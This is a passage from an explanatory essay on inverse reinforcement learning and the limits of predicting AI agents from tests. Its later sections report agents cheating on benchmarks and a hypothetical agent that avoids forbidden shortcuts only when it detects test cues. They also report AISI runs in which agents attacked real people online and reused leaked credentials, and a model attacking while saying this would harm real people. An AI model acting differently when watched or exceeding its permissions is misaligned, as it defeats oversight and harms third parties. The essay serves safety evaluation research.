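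The limits can supply information that an optimal demonstrator does not. Suppose one demonstrator stays in room A and is optimal. With the reward for staying set to 0, an agent that crosses and uses the device for ever collects r(A,cross) + r(B,use), so this sum is at most 0. Now suppose a second demonstrator does exactly that, and the observer knows that it loses at most 2 compared with the best policy. Then

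−2 ≤ r(A,cross) + r(B,use) ≤ 0.

The first demonstrator's behaviour gave no lower limit on the sum. The new limit excludes the bad-device reward, for which the sum is −10, but keeps the costly-door reward, for which it is −1. It also rules out treating either demonstrator as a perfect minimiser unless the stakes are small. But the observer still knows only the sum, so crossing could have a very negative reward if using the device has a very positive one.

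Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set, and strictly shrinks it if the new demonstrator spends enough of its time, relative to its ε, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. With enough coverage, the observer can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if every demonstrator is far from optimal.

They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals. In one version, each demonstrator knew about only one portal and ignored the others. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so a perfect score is 0. With their method, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them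 walked past most of the portals.

By the end, however, every portal had been used by at least one demonstrator. If none had used a particular portal, the observer could not have learned from the limits whether using it was worthwhile. The observer also has to choose the limits. If the second demonstrator in the two rooms really loses 10 and the observer sets a limit of 2, the method discards the true reward. A very high limit excludes almost no rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but this helps little with states that are also missing from the held-out data.

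### Agents trained in only some states

So far, the observer has had to infer the reward, but the designer of an artificial agent may know exactly which reward the training algorithm used. Suppose a designer trains an agent in room A with the original reward, 1 for staying and 0 for everything else, and keeps the door locked throughout. The agent learns to stay and gets the highest possible score. What it would do in room B never affects that score, so training does not favour "return" over "use" there.

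If someone places the agent in B, the reward implies that it should return to A, which is worth 1, rather than use the device for ever, which is worth 0. The agent may use the device anyway, because its policy is optimal from its starting state and its training did not require it to be optimal everywhere. Skalse and Abate note that two rewards that rank policies the same way still do so when the starting state changes. That result helps someone who computes a new policy from the reward, but it doesn't apply to a policy that training has already fixed.

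The distinction between planner and reward describes this case well. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who acts rationally in ordinary situations but follows a different policy after an AI system has manipulated them. An observer can explain all of the person's behaviour by saying either that their reward changed or that it stayed the same and they stopped acting on it. Similarly, "it values the device" and "it values staying in A but plans badly here" would fit the agent in room B equally well.

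In practice, a neural network does something definite in unfamiliar states, because it extends what it learned in familiar ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

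The designers knew the training reward, but predicting the agent's behaviour from it would have given the wrong answer. An observer applying IRL to recordings of the training levels would have done no better. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward on all of those levels, so the recordings provide no evidence for one over the other. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels made the agent more likely to pursue it.

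Such levels may be too rare to have much effect. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.1% of its average reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied training that minimises the largest expected loss on any level instead of maximising the average reward. They proved that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest loss. In their grid-world experiments, methods that search for high-loss levels were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. These methods can only use levels that the designer's generator can produce, so a room that stays closed in all of those levels remains unconstrained.

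## What follows for predicting AI systems

To apply these results to a language model, we have to define its states, actions and transitions. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses the most direct translation. The state is the context, meaning the prompt and every token (a word or piece of a word) the model has written so far. An action is the next token, and the transition adds it to the context. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser, one-step version, in which the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. For an agent that uses software tools, an action can also be a message or a tool call, and the next state includes any reply or tool output. The visited set consists of the contexts that arose in the tests someone ran.

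While a model writes a single response, the transitions are deterministic and known, which makes the reward easier to analyse. Suppose the model is soft-optimal and does not discount within a response. Then λ log π(a|s) equals the token's reward, plus the value of the next context, minus the value of the current one. If we add this up over all the tokens, the values in between cancel, which leaves

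λ log P(response|prompt) = total reward of the response − V(prompt).

The observer therefore learns how much better one response is than another to the same prompt, but not how the reward is divided among the tokens or whether the model gets more reward on one prompt than on another. Adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to a prompt wouldn't change the model's responses. Not being able to compare prompts matters once an agent can influence which context it faces next, for instance by asking the user a question.

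Contexts are also too numerous to list. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for the individual steps of a model's reasoning, describes the state space as almost infinite, so it estimates the necessary sums from samples. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) instead reduces an agent's records to an MDP with finitely many states. This requires deciding which contexts count as the same state. If the agent treats two contexts grouped into one state differently, the inferred reward blends the two.

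### Where the translation is loose

The operator of a language model partly controls its randomness by setting a sampling temperature, which divides the log-odds between tokens. If a model picks one token nine times as often as another at temperature 1, it picks it 81 times as often at temperature 0.5. An observer who didn't know about the change would conclude that the preference had doubled, from 2.2λ to 4.4λ. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so its choices reveal only inequalities, like those of an exactly optimal agent.

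Operators often discard unlikely tokens too. In a small demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. The discarded tokens never appear in the record because of this setting, not because of a strong aversion to them.

An observer with full access to the model can avoid both problems by reading the probability of every next token, including tokens the model never produces. The observer can also write any context and see how the model continues it, which an economist cannot do with a car buyer. But this tests only the contexts someone thinks to write, and a written context may not convincingly reproduce what a real tool or person would send back.

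A more basic difficulty is that the model may not be pursuing a reward at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL in which the permitted rewards are λ times the log-probabilities of the permitted policies. Developers pre-train language models by maximum likelihood on text. We can therefore describe a pre-trained model as pursuing a reward for likely text, but that only means it imitates text. So finding a reward that fits the model's behavior well is not evidence that the model has a goal. It would be better evidence if the same reward kept predicting the model's choices when their consequences changed.

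### Rewards inferred from language models

The assumption of soft optimality has a firmer basis for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of responses, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a baseline model. If training reaches its optimum, the reward of a response equals β log(π_E/π_0) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, where π_E and π_0 are the probabilities of the response under the trained and baseline models. A response that the trained model gives ten times as often as the baseline therefore has a reward 2.3β higher than one that both give equally often for the same prompt. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this formula.

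The formula describes only what training changed. If a model flatters the user in 30% of its responses to some prompt both before and after training, the inferred reward for flattery on that prompt is neutral, even though the trained model flatters often.

Several studies have tested whether IRL can recover a reward that the researchers already know because they used it to train the model.

| Study | Language models | Data | Result |
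|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | 1,500 sentences for fitting, 500 for testing | Separates toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Continuations of about 20 tokens, from a set of prompts that often provoke toxic text | Prefers the trained model's text to the baseline's in 75% (1 billion) and 77% (8 billion) of pairs |
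| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B, trained on each of five reward models | Up to 50,000 or more pairs of responses | Orders 84% to 88% of pairs as the known reward does |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. The first percentage is also weaker evidence about hidden goals than it looks. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted the reward to pairs of one non-toxic and one toxic text, so they had already chosen toxicity as the relevant difference. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which difference to look for.

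Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well but differed in how strongly they rewarded harmless text or penalised toxic text. The researchers regard this non-identifiability as a strength, because users can pick the version that suits them. That may help someone who wants a toxicity filter, but predicting the model requires knowing which version describes it.

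Bou and colleagues infer a probability distribution over rewards, which are weighted sums of features that a language model computes from the text. They update the distribution over five rounds of data and measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of its covariance, which fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. This number can fall a long way while part of the reward remains as uncertain as before. For example, with two weights that each start with variance 1, the log-determinant is 0. If the data reduce one variance to 0.0001 and leave the other at 1, it falls to −9.2.

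The method can also flag unfamiliar text, because the variance of the inferred reward rose with a text's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). Part of this correlation follows from the form of the model, since uncertain weights add more variance when the features they multiply are larger. The variance is a useful warning when new text has unusual features, but it can't reveal a difference that the features leave out, such as the piano in room C.

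Beigi and colleagues do not try to recover the exact training reward. They want one that explains how RLHF changed the model's behaviour.

All three groups also tested the inferred rewards by using them to train new language models. In Bou and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on the first round's reward wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but do not continue the text. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward did. Accuracy on pairs would not have revealed the problem, since it was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five. Such fragments were probably rare in the original pairs, so a reward could fit the pairs well and still rate the fragments highly.

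Beigi and colleagues' new models were hard to tell from the originals. GPT-4, acting as judge, picked their responses over the originals' 46% to 49% of the time. But reproducing the behaviour doesn't require finding the right reward. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same kind of pairs without inferring a separate reward, did slightly better in a comparison (49.6% against 48.1%).

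Some of these tests used new text. Joselowitz and colleagues added toxic words to harmless sentences and found that the reward fell, as it should. In their small demonstration, a reward fitted without any toxic examples still reached a precision of 0.64, where guessing would give about 0.5. But in the main experiments of all three studies, the model only responds to a prompt in text. None of them tests whether the inferred reward predicts the model's use of a new kind of action.

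*A Context Engineering Framework* applies IRL to agents that act over many steps. Because it aims to improve the agent, it learns a reward from rankings of the agent's past attempts, which another language model can supply. This reward describes the ranker's preferences and may differ from anything the agent pursues.

### Options that no test has opened

Suppose every test gives an agent tools for searching files and writing reports, and a company then deploys it with an added tool for sending email. No action in the tests leads to a sent email, so situations where the agent could send one are like the locked room C. Any rewards for sending email fit the tests equally well. Running more of the same tests would not narrow them down, and neither would knowing one action's reward in advance, because that method, as Kang describes it, identifies rewards only on the demonstrator's visited set.

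The tests can support a prediction about email only if something, such as shared features, links email to what the agent did with its other tools. Suppose that in the tests the agent could leak confidential information in its reports and did so 1% of the time. If λ = 1 and the agent made a single choice between leaking and not leaking, the reward for leaking was 4.6 lower. If leaking by email has the same reward, the agent will do it 1% of the time. But an email reaches someone outside the company, which no action in the tests did, so the tests can't show what weight the agent puts on reaching outsiders. If that weight is 3, the agent will leak by email 17% of the time, and if it is −3, it will do so 0.05% of the time.

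Some researchers who use IRL to train language models are more optimistic. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues that recovering the reward behind demonstrations lets a model make goal-directed decisions "even in unseen states". *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) belongs to the same line of work, which learns rewards from human examples. The argument has some force against pure imitation, where small errors lead the model into unfamiliar contexts and then to more errors. A learned reward can help it recover.

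Inverse reinforcement learning fits the same demonstrations as ordinary supervised training and adds only the requirement that the policy be optimal for some reward in a chosen class. If that class includes the log-probabilities of every policy, the requirement excludes no policy. Any reliable guidance in unseen states must then come from restrictions on the reward, and those restrictions can be wrong. A trained agent will do something definite with a new tool, as the CoinRun agent did when the coin moved, but that doesn't make its behaviour predictable from earlier tests.

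It can even be hard to tell whether a test made an option available to an agent. An agent that never cheated may have declined to cheat or had no opportunity. *BenchShield* (2026) studies agents that get a high score on a benchmark without doing the task properly. It gave a language model 40 records of agents' actions, with the task descriptions and results, and asked which agents had cheated. The model was right only 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. An investigator also needs the configuration of the task and the software environment, in addition to such records, to find out whether an agent had an opportunity to cheat.

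In the earlier bound of about 3/n on the rate of an action that never appears in the record, n counts only the tests in which the agent could have taken that action. If an agent passes 3,000 tests without cheating but could have cheated in only 30, the bound is 10%, not 0.1%.

### When the model can recognise a test

The context includes everything the model reads, and some of it may reveal that the model is being tested. For example, a company may have an invented name, or a computer may have no history of use. If the tests contain such a cue and real use does not, real use can lie outside the visited set even when the tools and tasks are the same.

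Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut whenever a cue is absent and never when it is present, and nine in ten tests contain the cue. An observer who does not record the cue sees the shortcut in 10% of tests, infers that the agent's reward function gives it a mild penalty of 2.2λ, and expects the same rate in real use. If the cue is absent in real use, the agent will take the shortcut every time.

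In the economists' model that Rawat and Rust survey, the random shocks are also hidden from the observer, but their distribution stays the same after a policy change. A test cue, however, may be present in nearly every test and almost never in real use.

A cue can also affect behaviour by changing the model's beliefs about the consequences of its actions. Suppose an agent's reward for an attack is 2 if the victims are simulated and −4 if they are real. With λ = 1, an agent that assigns a 10% probability to the victims being real has an expected reward of 1.4 and attacks 80% of the time. At 90%, its expected reward is −3.4 and it attacks 3% of the time. A second agent's reward is 1.4 whether or not the victims are real, so it attacks 80% of the time whatever it believes. If every test looks 90% likely to be a simulation, the two agents behave identically in all of them.

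### The AISI tests of July 2026

A recent case illustrates these problems, although nobody used it to test IRL. In July 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. Scientific American reports that the runs involved seven models, with 17 of the actions coming from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

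AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a closed system. In a sealed network, the same agents could not have reached anyone outside, so the record would have contained none of these 19 actions. No one could have told from it which agents would take such actions if they could.

The 10 runs are about 8% of the total, but this is a poor estimate of how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do.

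The runs were not independent either. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, one agent left behind account credentials that agents in later runs found and used, so it changed the states that those agents visited. Some guarantees, such as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's on sample size, assume independent trajectories.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, as it had in the original incident, and gave invalid justifications for this belief. That could fit an agent that avoids harming people but misjudges whether they are real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real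 people. This is harder to explain as an honest mistake, unless the model acts on different beliefs from the ones it uses to answer questions. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

### What other evidence can add

Testers can often simulate an option that would be dangerous to make available, such as by providing an email tool that delivers nothing. This adds the option to the visited set, but the result applies to real use only if the agent treats the simulated tool like the real one. In the AISI case, Mythos 5 frequently attacked in both settings. Good behaviour in the simulation would have been weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test may hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

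Testers can find out whether a cue matters by running the same task with and without it and comparing how often the agent takes each action. If they also change what the actions lead to, they may be able to separate the agent's rewards from its expectations, as long as the reward stays the same. But a cue that the testers haven't noticed will probably be present in every test environment.

Testers can ask a model whether it would take any option they can describe. But answering is itself an action, and the reward for an answer may have little to do with the reward for the act it describes. Testers can check how well a model's answers match its conduct where they can observe both. To rely on its answers about options they cannot give it, they have to assume that the two match there too, and Mythos 5's attacks show that a model may not act in line with what it says about harm.

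Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks, so it offers evidence that does not come from behaviour. Beigi and colleagues apply it to the reward they inferred. They break the reward network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, then look for those that are unusually active in known examples of bad responses. Scores based on these features gave a bad response a higher score than an acceptable one 86% to 91% of the time. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 bad examples, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits its use against behaviour nobody has anticipated. The features also belong to the observer's reward network, not to the language model whose behaviour that network explains.

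Researchers can study the language model directly and might find a pattern of activity that appears when the model classifies its situation as a test. As with the poker player's decision procedure, they would first have to establish what the pattern represents. They could then alter the pattern and see whether the model acts differently. To predict what the model will do with a new tool, they would still need reason to think that the pattern affects its behavior in the same way when the tool is available.
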